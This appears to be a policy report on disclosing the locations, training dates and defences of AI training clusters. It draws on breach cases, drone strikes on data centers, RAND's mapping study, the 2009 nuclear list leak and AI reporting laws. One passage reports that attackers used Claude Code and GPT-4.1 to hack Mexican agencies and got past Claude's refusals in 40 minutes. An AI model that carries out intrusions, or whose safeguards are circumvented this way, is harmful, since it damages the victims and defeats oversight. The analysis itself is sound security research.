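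The group may have exaggerated. Have I Been Pwned's *CyrusOne Data Breach* describes the data the group eventually published as mostly business contact details, with some support tickets and other operational information. How the attackers got in is unknown. According to Clubic's *ShinyHunters affirme avoir volé les plans et secrets de sécurité*, no CyrusOne customer had reported a resulting intrusion as of late August.

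The reports on the eight cases don't describe any attacker using a data center's location to carry out the attack. At CyrusOne, the attackers claimed to have learned about the buildings after breaking in. A company that doesn't publish its site details can therefore still have them stolen from its landlord.

The CyrusOne case also suggests how a location could help a remote attacker. TechRadar and Clubic both warn that someone who knows which building a customer rents, and who the customer deals with there, can send a much more convincing fake message. A caller who claims to be a technician at the right site, working on the right contract, is more likely to talk an employee into approving access. The address helps a little with this, but the names, contracts and support tickets help far more.

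### What eight cases cannot show

Leaving out CyrusOne, where it is not known how the attackers got in, location played no reported part in any of the seven cases. Even if these were a random sample of all intrusions and the reports were complete, they would be compatible with location playing a part in a third of all intrusions. If location helped in a share *p* of all intrusions, the chance of seeing no such case among seven would be (1 − *p*)⁷, which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 35 percent.

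The sample also isn't random, because it contains only the intrusions that companies noticed and somebody made public. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most persistent groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the heavily resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. IAPS says that most AI companies have no duty to report incidents. OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

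This gap matters most for attacks that require knowing the location. Criminals who want a ransom announce themselves, and they mostly attack over the network. A state that hid a device near a training cluster would try never to be found. The public record would look much the same whether such operations never happened or were fairly common, so it is better evidence about ordinary crime than about espionage.

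The eight cases also include no intrusion into a gigawatt training cluster and no tampering with a frontier training run. They show how attackers get into the companies around such a cluster, which is relevant because those companies hold the credentials and write the software. An attack on the cluster itself might look different.

None of these cases is direct evidence that publishing a location led to a cyberattack. Such evidence would be hard to recognise because the addresses of many large sites are public, so an attack on one of them will nearly always come after publication, whether or not publication contributed to it. Showing a link would require more specific evidence, such as an attacker's notes that cite the announcement, or company records showing that attempts on a site rose after it was named but did not rise at similar sites. Companies already log attempts to get in, so they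 could collect the second kind of evidence.

### Where the location plainly matters

A missile or drone strike needs the target's coordinates. In March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS confirmed this in a statement reported in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) and in *Iran’s revenge*, an Associated Press report by Chan (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, writes that these are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region.

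On 2 April the Financial Times reported a second Iranian strike on AWS in Bahrain, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Bahrain facility struck for second time* (2026). AWS's whole Bahrain region went offline that month. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in September AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. AWS designs its regions to survive the loss of a data center, but the damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones.

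Iran managed this with little knowledge of what the buildings were used for. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence institute, judges it highly likely that Iran targeted the Emirati sites on purpose and highly unlikely that it knew whether the American or Israeli military used them. Cloud companies do not publish which customer's work is in which building, and they can move that work. Iran's Revolutionary Guard told state media that the strikes were meant to find out what role the sites played in supporting its enemies.

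That attacker needed to know only that a data center belonged to an American company and where it was (levels 1 and 2). It didn't need to know what was running inside (level 3), because the strikes served their purpose regardless. RUSI suggests that they imposed costs on the Gulf states and American firms, and made ordinary people feel the effects of the war. Iran's threat against Stargate UAE in April likewise concerned a site that was still under construction.

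A cyberattacker who wants a model's weights gains nothing from getting into the wrong building but, unlike a physical attacker, can often reach the right machines without knowing which building they are in. Damage from a cyberattack can also spread further than damage from a drone, which destroys only what it hits. Chan points out that software failures at AWS have caused outages around the world, whereas the first strikes caused only local disruption. An intruder with the right credentials can move from one site to the next, as happened inside Hugging Face.

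A gigawatt training cluster would probably suffer more from a strike than AWS did. Most AWS customers in the two regions had moved elsewhere before the losses became permanent, but a company halfway through a training run at a single site would have to find another gigawatt of idle chips. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, adds that AI data centers tend to be far larger than the facilities Iran hit, and so are easier targets. These are good reasons to defend such sites or build them out of an enemy's range, but not to keep their locations from hackers.

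### AI tools and cheap reconnaissance

AI systems can now do much of an intruder's work. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a small group used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that roughly 1,000 written requests led to more than 5,000 commands, and that Claude generated and carried out about three quarters of the remote hacking activity. Claude refused some requests, but the group got around its safeguards in 40 minutes.

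The group's use of GPT-4.1 is more relevant to location. They built a tool that fed the model material from 305 servers and produced 2,597 reports on what they had found. The same ability to sort through many documents would help someone trying to work out who uses a data center from permits, job advertisements and financial filings. Tracking a company's projects once took a staff of analysts, but a criminal group may now be able to do a passable version in an afternoon.

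Cheap tools have two opposing effects on the risk added by announcing a site's location. If attackers can find the site on their own, each of them learns less from the announcement. But cheap tools also increase the number of people who can attack at all, and each of these people might make some use of the announcement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups are capable of attacking a company. Each has a 60 percent chance of failing to find the training site on its own, and knowing the site raises a group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. Chances this small roughly add up, so publishing the location adds 10 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.6 points to the overall risk. Now suppose AI tools cut the 60 percent to 10 percent but raise the number of capable groups to 100. Publication then adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 point. It adds a sixth as much risk per group as before, but more in total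 because there are ten times as many groups. With 60 groups it would add the same 0.6 points as before, and with fewer it would add less.

Nobody knows the real numbers, but how AI tools change the added risk from publishing depends on the level of detail. Attackers can use these tools to piece together a site's existence, and probably its main user, from public documents. The tools cannot find a training schedule that isn't in any document they can read. For levels 1 and 2, attackers are becoming less likely to miss the information on their own, which offsets at least part of the growth in their number. For level 3, the chance that they would miss it stays high while their number grows, so the dates and site of a particular run become more worth protecting as these tools spread.

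AI tools might also let an attacker try every candidate site at once. In the earlier example of eight sites, an attacker who could do that gained nothing from the announcement, as long as the company didn't notice the attempts. But defenders have AI tools too. Hugging Face first spotted its intruder with the help of AI that filtered its security data, then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from over 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days.

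## What happened when the locations of other sensitive sites were published

Too few attacks on AI clusters have been recorded to show whether publishing a cluster's location makes an attack more likely. But American officials have had to decide since before AI clusters existed whether the public should be able to look up refineries, dams and nuclear stores, and some information got out regardless of what they decided.

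### American maps after September 11

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US federal agencies quickly removed maps and other location data from their websites and from public libraries, with little guidance about which data were dangerous. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces maps and imagery for American intelligence, asked RAND to study the problem, and RAND published *Mapping the Risks* in 2004.

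To learn what information attackers need, RAND's researchers began by planning imaginary attacks on a piece of critical infrastructure, a military base and a place where crowds gather, and estimated the damage with methods the American military uses. They found that an attacker choosing a target has to know what exists and where, which is easy to find out. To plan the attack, they may need the internal layout, the weak points and the current security routine, very little of which is public.

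The team then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programs and offices, at 30 agencies, that published location data. From these it chose the 629 databases that seemed most likely to reveal something sensitive about an important site. It asked how useful each would be to an attacker and whether the attacker could get the same information elsewhere. To answer the second question, it visited more than 2,000 non-federal websites and collected over 300 alternative sources.

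| Judgment | Databases | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Might contain useful information, at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to get elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

RAND's experts on location data produced the figure of 493 before consulting its experts on targeting. They knew what the databases contained but had not yet considered what an attack requires, and they flagged almost 14 times as many databases as the team eventually judged useful. An AI company could make the same mistake if it asked data center experts what to keep secret without also asking people who know how intrusions work.

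The Houchin oil platform, off the coast of California, shows why so few databases passed the test of availability. A federal website gave its distance from shore, the depth of the water and a map. The county government also published a map, and nautical charts had to show the platform so that ships could avoid it. A scuba-diving magazine described the swimming conditions around it, and a television episode set entirely on the platform showed the inside. RAND found a similar variety of sources for an oil refinery at Marcus Hook, Pennsylvania, including a security magazine that reported the number of guards.

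Agencies had already withdrawn or password-protected the four databases that passed both tests. RAND could not open two of them, so it ranked those without seeing their current contents. It also identified 35 other databases that agencies had withdrawn, none of which ranked as high. RAND said removing those 35 might have been prudent just after the attacks, but that the agencies should now reconsider.

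*Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security* (Moulton, 2004), an article for an advocacy group, goes too far in treating the study as proof that the removals had been unnecessary, because the agencies had removed the four databases that RAND thought deserved a closer look. The headline of RAND's press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), is closer to the findings, because "unique" allows that the data may be useful but easy to get elsewhere. RAND's summary of the study, *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, adds that attackers might still be able to exploit public location data.

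The rankings were also the team's own judgments about hypothetical attackers. To be cautious, RAND gave a database the higher rank when in doubt. It also picked the most worrying databases it could find, so dangerous ones probably made up an even smaller share of all federal location data than of its sample.

A bigger problem with applying the result to AI is that agencies had screened the data long before 2001. As RAND acknowledges, most sensitive federal information had never been public. The study therefore shows that information officials had once considered safe to release was mostly still safe, but not that they could safely have released the rest. The address of a gigawatt data center resembles the information RAND examined, since local governments and utilities routinely publish such details. A training schedule is more like the information agencies never released.

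RAND also found that withdrawing information often does not work. The US Geological Survey took down a database of drinking water sources after the attacks, but a few states still had the same information online. Similarly, an AI company can remove a data center's address from its own website but not from the county's planning records.

### Chemical plants

American rules on chemical plants treat a plant's location differently from the harm an accident there could do. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the Toxics Release Inventory, an online database that lists industrial plants' addresses and the toxic chemicals they release. Using the Marcus Hook refinery as a test case, RAND judged the database to be of little use to an attacker, because the information was not detailed or current enough to plan an attack and was easy to find elsewhere.

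According to RAND, the inventory has also helped towns prepare for chemical emergencies, and the publicity has pushed many companies to pollute less. RAND calls the effect on pollution well known but gives no figures. Belfield similarly suggests that publishing a cluster's energy source would make AI companies compete on emissions. The EPA collects the inventory's figures once a year, so this kind of pressure does not seem to depend on advance notice.

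Plants that hold hazardous chemicals must estimate how the worst possible accident would affect their surroundings. A 1999 law, the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security, and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, requires that the public have access to these estimates. The open question was whether to put them on the internet, where anyone in the world could read them.

The Department of Justice (2000) assessed the "increased risk" of terrorism and other crime from posting these scenarios online. An AI company likewise has to estimate how much announcing where it trains would increase the risk of attack before it does so.

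By the time of RAND's study, people could read the scenarios in EPA reading rooms but not online, where access would have been easy and anonymous. Someone who lives near a plant can find out in one trip how far a gas cloud might travel, but it would be much harder for someone to compare hundreds of plants and pick the deadliest. RAND cites the reading rooms as a precedent for limited public access but does not measure whether they have prevented any attacks.

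A chemical plant's address helps attackers find it, while a worst-case scenario for the plant also helps them decide whether it is worth attacking. RAND thought attackers would greatly value information about an attack's consequences beyond what is obvious. Announcing that a company's next flagship model is training at a certain site provides some of both kinds of information, because it identifies the site and what the company could lose there.

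### The nuclear list of 2009

On 7 May 2009, the US Government Printing Office posted on its website a 266-page draft declaration describing hundreds of civilian nuclear sites and activities. The declaration was for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Federation of American Scientists found the document on 1 June and posted a copy on its own website. News organizations reported the story the next day, and the Printing Office took the document down.

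Besides addresses, the draft included 14 diagrams of buildings or facilities and the building and vault numbers for the highly enriched uranium stored at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. Parts of the draft were at level 4 of the four levels used for AI clusters.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, worked out how this had happened. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009) describes a series of misunderstandings:

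1. The agencies that supplied the information treated it as restricted, but the combined document carried almost no American security markings. Nearly every page had an IAEA marking, "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", which has no legal force in the United States.
2. The State Department described the contents as "Sensitive but Unclassified", a label that several of the officials who later handled the document did not understand.
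3. The White House sent the document to Congress without saying clearly that nobody should publish it.
4. A clerk in the House of Representatives locked it in a safe while she asked four different offices what to do. She came away believing that she could have it printed because it was unclassified.
5. The Printing Office's staff checked the format and page numbers, which was all their job required.

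No one in this chain meant to publish the list. American agencies had at least 107 different markings for sensitive but unclassified documents at the time, so the confusion is not very surprising. An AI company that tells a government in confidence where it trains its models runs the same risk of accidental publication, even if every official who handles the information is honest.

Officials said most of the nuclear information on the list was already public, but they worried that someone with bad intentions could make use of having so much of it in one place. They also worried that other countries might look for mistakes in the declaration and press the IAEA to inspect American sites more thoroughly, which would take inspectors away from countries such as Iran and Syria.

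Officials at the Department of Energy, the Department of Commerce and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told GAO that the release did not appear to have damaged national security. The sites reviewed their security, and the Department of Energy did not increase security at any of its sites. Of the sites the commission regulates, only the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida expressed concern, about its spent fuel pool. But the plant's location was already public, and satellite images showed the building with the pool. The plant's operators decided that their existing security was sufficient.

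The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) criticized GAO for calling the document sensitive even though it had done no harm. FAS's *GAO: Release of Nuclear Document Caused No Damage* overstates GAO's finding. About seven months after the release, GAO reported what officials believed, but the agencies had not formally assessed the damage. They thought an assessment was unnecessary because they had checked the draft several times beforehand to keep out anything that directly affected national security.

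The agencies had prepared the list for an international body and removed the most dangerous details first. Its release appears to have been harmless partly because of this careful review, which limits what the case can show about AI clusters. A company that published its floor plans without such a review could not expect the same result.

The release was also impossible to reverse. By December the Printing Office had about 670 of the more than 900 printed copies in a safe, but GAO had found copies of the document on several websites in October.

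### Amazon's data center addresses

The closest precedent for publishing an AI cluster's location is WikiLeaks' 2018 publication of an internal list of Amazon's data centers. Amazon had kept most of the addresses quiet, partly for security reasons. If an address were very useful for breaking into a cloud company's computers, one would expect to see evidence of that in this case.

The reports on the intrusions described earlier, including the LiteLLM case that affected AWS, do not mention attackers using the list. The list also could not have given Iran the addresses of the data centers it struck in 2026, because it dated from 2015, before AWS opened its regions in Bahrain and the Emirates.

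The leak may have caused harm that never became known. An attacker who used the list to choose which building to approach, or to make a fake call to a technician more convincing, would have had no reason to tell anyone. The list also showed where AWS had buildings, but not which customer's work was in them on a given day. The leak is therefore a precedent for publishing that a site exists and who owns it, but a poor one for announcing a training run.

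### Where the comparisons break down

In these cases, people mostly feared bombs, sabotage and chemical releases. RAND studied only physical attacks and left out information without a geographical element, including information about computer systems. This focus on physical attacks strengthens the case for publishing a data center's address. If public location data did little to help even a truck bomber, it should help a hacker less, because a hacker can usually work from anywhere.

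That reasoning does not extend to a training run, because the bomber gained little mainly because the data were available elsewhere. RAND counted looking at a site as one way to get the information, and this works well for many sites, such as bridges. But looking at a data center, even from close by, does not reveal whose model is training inside. An announcement that names the run could therefore give an attacker information that is not available elsewhere, even when the building is in every public database.

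RAND concluded that target locations are easy to find, but it advised caution about information that reveals a hidden weak point, such as a place in the power grid that a surprisingly large area depends on. An attacker might be able to see every substation in the region without knowing which one matters. A company with several large data centers has a similar weak point if its next model depends on only one of them. Naming the training site would reveal that weak point in a way that publishing a map of all the sites would not.

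The attackers RAND considered could also choose a different refinery or weapon if they lacked information about their first target, which helps explain why no single database was essential to them. A criminal gang that wants a ransom can likewise change its target or method. But a rival state that wants to delay a particular model has to find the site where that model is training, and without that information the attack could be impossible.

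The study also excluded sensitive information that someone could create by combining several sources, which is what worried officials about the nuclear list. RAND said its results did not rule out this danger. The study's low counts apply to each database separately, so they may understate what an attacker could learn by combining them.

### Why a lack of recorded harm proves little

Serious attacks on well-guarded sites are rare, so a long quiet period is likely even if publication makes them more common. Suppose that a government publishes a list of 300 sites, and that each would otherwise have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious attack each year. Over ten years, the expected number of attacks without the list would be:

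300 × 10 × 0.0001 = 0.3

With 0.3 attacks expected over the ten years, the chance of seeing none would be about 74 percent. If publishing the list doubled the risk at every site, the expected number would rise to 0.6, but the chance of seeing none would still be about 55 percent. Ten years without an attack would therefore be only about 1.35 times as likely if the list were harmless as if it had doubled the risk. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with any rare event, and it is worse for AI because there are far fewer gigawatt clusters than 300.

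The record is even weaker evidence about espionage, because a theft of model weights can go unnoticed, unlike an explosion at a refinery. The precedents can make extreme claims less plausible, such as the claim that publishing an address soon leads to disaster, but they cannot show whether publishing it raises the risk of theft slightly, say from 1 percent to 1.5 percent.

### A training run ends

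A refinery's address remains about as useful to an attacker for decades because the refinery stays where it is, whereas a training run lasts for weeks or months and its location is much less useful once it ends.

Unlike the owner of a refinery, an AI company can therefore wait to publish until the sensitive part of the information is out of date. RAND lists releasing less current data as one way to make it less useful to attackers while keeping much of its value to everyone else. An AI company could do this by publishing the site and dates of a training run after it has finished. Outsiders could still compare the size of the cluster and the length of the run with the company's other claims, but they would lose the chance to raise concerns before training began.

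A leaked training schedule would also go out of date faster than a leaked list of buildings. WikiLeaks published Amazon's list about three years after Amazon compiled it, and many of the buildings were presumably still in use. A training schedule that old would describe a run that had ended long before, for a model the company had probably already replaced.

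## When full information should go only to trusted actors

Naming a training site only after the run has ended protects the run but leaves governments uninformed while it is under way. Restricted sharing can fill that gap. The company publishes whatever would be of no real use to an attacker and gives the rest, in confidence, to bodies that can use it and keep it safe. Belfield adopts this approach as a fallback wherever full publication could increase risk.

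In Belfield's clearest example, a company could tell the public whether it considers its data center secure enough to meet its Seoul commitments, and tell its home government which RAND security level it has reached and how. Some companies already tell the public more. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) notes that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 describes the model as aligned with SL2. Belfield doesn't object to companies disclosing more, as long as it doesn't add risk.

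A body should receive the confidential part only if it can use the information. A national cyber agency can warn a company that a foreign service is probing its cluster, and an AI security institute can reserve staff for testing if it knows when training will end. The body must also be able to protect what it receives. The office that collects the forms may be much worse at this than the best government agencies, so AI Frontiers' argument that no private company can match the government's expertise in defending against hostile states may be true only of those agencies.

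The Commitments mention home governments, but Belfield also wants to reassure governments that there are no secret training runs on their territory. If an American company trained a model in Abu Dhabi, the Emirates would need to know about the site and its power supply, but would have less use for the details of the company's defences. The United States might want those details to help protect the model.

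### Turning the proportionality clause into a procedure

The Commitments allow a company to withhold information if publishing it would add risk out of proportion to the public benefit, but they do not explain how to judge this. A company could ask four questions about each item:

1. *Can outsiders already find it?* If a permit or a satellite image gives the fact away, confirming it adds little. RAND asked the same about federal maps in 2004.
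2. *Would it help an attacker, and how?* Somebody who understands intrusions should answer this and name the attack. "A thief could time the theft" is a reason to withhold a date, but "it is sensitive" is not.
3. *What would the public gain?* The answer should say who would use the information and for what.
4. *Would a later or less precise version do nearly as well?*

The company should publish an item if outsiders can easily find it or if it wouldn't help an attacker. Otherwise, the company should use the last two questions to decide whether to publish the item later, publish a less precise version or withhold it from the public. Trusted actors should get the full version if they have a use for it. For some items, such as a floor plan of the computer halls, nobody outside the company needs to keep a copy. The company should also ask the first two questions about the announcement as a whole,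 because facts that are harmless separately can help an attacker when combined.

The fourth question can change the result even when publication passes the proportionality test. Suppose, with invented figures, that naming the site of a run in advance is worth $8 million to the public but adds half a percentage point to the chance of a theft that would cost $1 billion. The expected harm is $5 million, which is less than the benefit, so the company has no reason under the clause to stay silent. But if naming the site after the run would still be worth $6 million and would add only $0.5 million of expected harm, the net benefit would be $5.5 million instead of $3 million, so the company should wait.

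Nobody can put a reliable dollar figure on the risks and benefits of disclosure, and cautious people will tend to withhold whatever they are unsure about. A company can limit this by withholding such information for a fixed period, such as until the model's release, and then publishing it unless there is a new reason not to.

### Applying it to eight items

The recommendations below apply these questions to a gigawatt site. They are a judgment based on the evidence, and neither Belfield nor any of the laws discussed below states them in this form.

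| Item | For the public | For trusted actors | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Publish once construction starts | The same | Capable states can find it anyway, and neighbors have an interest in it |
| Owner | Publish | The same, with a named contact | Permits often show it, and people need to know who is responsible |
| Energy source | Publish the type and yearly totals | Backup supplies and critical grid connections | On-site turbines are visible, but a hidden weak point would help a saboteur |
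| Total computing power of the site | Publish a rounded figure | Chip counts | Outsiders can estimate it and need it to check other claims |
| Tenant | Publish the main tenants once a year | The current full list | Contracts often reveal the main tenants, and a yearly list does not show who is training now |
| Assignment of a run to a site | Publish after the run | Before the run | It is hard to discover and helps an attacker who wants one particular model |
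| Dates of a run | Publish the expected quarter before, exact dates after | Exact dates, shortly before | The public needs time to prepare but does not need the day |
| Defences | Publish an independent verdict | Details, read at the company's premises | Details help many kinds of attacker, while a verdict can expose weak security |

The recommendation on tenants is among the less certain. Small tenants in a shared building may be impossible to identify from outside, and naming them would do little for accountability. The case for naming a company that rents most of a gigawatt campus is much stronger.

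Delaying disclosure of where a model was trained also has drawbacks. If a company trains three models in a row at one site and says so each time, attackers can make a good guess about where it will train the fourth. Weights may also stay at the site after training ends, so before disclosing the site, the company should move or delete any copies it no longer needs there. It could then publish a year's training locations together, along with the total number of operations for each run. If the company has only one site big enough for its next model, attackers can guess the location anyway, and the training dates become the information worth protecting.

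Publishing the expected quarter instead of an exact date should be enough for the schools and job centers that Belfield wants to forewarn. A thief aiming for the last week of training would still have to guess among about 13 weeks, and rivals would also learn less. Testers need a more precise date, but there are few of them and they can agree to keep it confidential.

The risk of publishing electricity use can depend on how detailed the figures are. Readings every few minutes might reveal when a large training run starts and stops, which a yearly total cannot do. A company with a good reason to withhold the readings may therefore have no good reason to withhold the total.

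### What the United States required until January 2025

In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to clusters in a single data center with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second.

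In H100s, using the 8-bit speed from the earlier example, that capacity is

10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 chips

At 1,360 watts each, these chips would need about 69 MW. An H100 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so using that speed would double both the number of chips and the power they need. Either way, a gigawatt site would have been far above the threshold.

Companies developing the most powerful models also had to report their training plans and how they protected the training process and the weights. Until the department chose another threshold, this applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which the gigawatt cluster described earlier would perform in about two days. The order also required the department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models, so the government would have learned about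 some of these customers even if they reported nothing themselves.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to AI developers in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent system, which the Federal Register (2024) describes:

1. Each quarter, a company emails BIS about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any new large cluster, that it plans for the next six months.
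2. BIS replies with questions, which the company must answer within 30 days.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct them. If they are unclear, it has seven days to explain.
4. A company with nothing further to report confirms this every quarter and can stop after seven quarters in a row.

BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The law barred BIS from publishing their answers unless the President decided that withholding them was contrary to the national defense. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, so the agency had apparently not yet chosen a secure system. Email would have been a poor choice for a notice that revealed a company's training plans six months ahead.

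BIS also dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data center, and raised the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits per second. The revised definition could arguably have covered linked campuses such as Microsoft's Fairwater sites, although it still referred to "data center networking", which might exclude long-distance links.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. This removed the instruction that the proposed rule was meant to carry out. The 2024 survey could not replace regular reports. For example, Colossus 1 started running months after BIS sent out the survey, and its main user has since changed.

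### What the EU, California and New York ask for

The EU's AI Act relies partly on confidential reporting. Annex XI lists the technical documentation that a company must keep for a general-purpose model, including the computing used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. It does not specifically require the location of the training cluster. The company must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request but does not have to publish it. A company must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The gigawatt cluster would perform that many in about five hours.

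Companies can voluntarily use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter send the AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models. They publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce the gravest risks, and may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. This is a working example of restricted sharing, though the documents mostly cover the model rather than the building where it is trained.

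California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires companies to publish a report at a later stage, when they release a new model or substantially change an existing one, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The report covers details such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say whether outside evaluators took part. Companies may redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

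In California, reports of serious safety incidents go to the state and are exempt from public-records requests, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The legislature found that such reporting helps the government respond if models develop dangerous capabilities (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The government does not need a list of training sites for this purpose.

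New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says the statement should give the company's identity and contact information, and its ownership if it is privately or closely held. The developer will also send the department a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, every three months unless the department agrees to another schedule.

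New York's RAISE Act allows redactions on much the same grounds as California's law. But the law firm Davis Polk notes that a company must describe and justify each redaction in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years. The version signed in 2025 had stronger checks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety protocols and required a yearly independent audit. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced that version.

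The items these summaries list for California and New York do not include the location of a training cluster, so neither state's law fills the gap that the federal order left.

### Declarations under a treaty

An international agreement would need a much fuller list. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for limiting or monitoring AI development, and found that seven include a register of where AI chips are. They expect most existing chips to come under control through declarations each state makes when it joins. Satellites and informants would then help find anything left out. The declarations make that search easier because inspectors can ask about any large data center that isn't listed.

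Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to check a declaration. International inspectors could visit each site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This could start immediately if governments allowed it. Alternatively, future chips could prove roughly where they are by exchanging signals with servers in known places. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away:

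200 km per millisecond × 2 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 200 km

The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further, and could show which country a chip is in without revealing the building. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Inspectors would also want to know what the chips are doing. One method that Scher and Thiergart discuss is to account for all the time that the chips are available. Suppose that a declared site has 100,000 H100s, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors have verified the use of 70 million. At 40 percent utilisation, the remaining two million chip-hours are enough for

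2 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁴ operations

If the treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the unverified time at this site was too short for a violation that month. Inspectors would have to add up the unverified time from other sites and months, because a state could spread one run across them.

The difficult part is verifying the 70 million hours without revealing secrets. Inspectors might rerun samples of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, though there are likely to be few of these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends technologies that would let a state prove it has followed the rules without exposing its models, data or code, but many of them do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

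The public might not see this information, but under an agreement between the United States and China, the inspectors might report to both governments. Each country would then be giving information to the state most able to attack it. Disclosing a site's address adds little risk, because either government can find the other's gigawatt sites anyway. The dates of a training run and details of the site's defences would help an attacker more. A treaty could limit inspectors to the site and its chip-hours during a run, and let them find out only after it ends which model the company trained.

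*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that verification could leak secrets or concentrate power. It suggests limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### A register is itself a target

A government register would contain the plans of many companies, so one successful break-in could expose all of them. It would also be an additional copy. Suppose that an intruder has a 2 percent chance each year of stealing the training schedule from the company, and a separate 2 percent chance of stealing it from the register. The chance that the schedule leaks is then

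1 − 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 4 percent

The register has nearly doubled the chance that the schedule leaks, but a leaked schedule is much less serious than a stolen model. If a leak raises the chance of a successful intrusion into the cluster by two percentage points, a 2 percent chance of a leak from the register adds only 0.04 points. If the cluster already faces a 4 percent yearly risk of intrusion, the government's warnings and help would have to reduce that to 3.96 percent to offset the increase.

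The register would add more risk if it included the company's defences. If leaked security plans raised the chance of a successful intrusion by 20 percentage points, the register would add 0.4 points to the overall risk, a tenth of its original level. Government experts can read such plans at the company's premises and take away only their conclusions.

A government can also reduce the risk by keeping training schedules for less time. BIS wanted up to six months' notice, so the entry for a 90-day run could have remained sensitive for about 270 days. With a month's notice and deletion at the end of the run, that period would fall to about 120 days. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act already requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect it, and delete it when they no longer need it.

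Storing company names and sites in separate systems would force a thief to break into both to match them. This helps less if the same officials have passwords to both. The public part of the register doesn't need this protection, because anyone can already read its list of sites and owners.

### Recipients who leak or turn hostile

Even an honest official can leak information by accident, as happened when the American nuclear list was published in 2009. AI Frontiers, which advocates that companies tell the government more about their unreleased models, reports that a Department of Government Efficiency employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Such access is potentially much more useful to an intruder than a data center's address.

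The risk of a leak grows as more people hold the information. California can share its incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, though officials must consider the risks to cybersecurity and trade secrets. If ten offices held the same document and each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10 percent.

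A government may also be hostile to the developer. Officials could use a training schedule to pressure a company during a dispute, or pass it to a favored competitor. Under the BIS proposal, the President alone could have lifted the ban on publication. A law can reduce these dangers by stating what officials may use the information for, naming the offices that may see it, requiring a record of every access, and punishing misuse. It can do little if the people who enforce it are the ones misusing the information.

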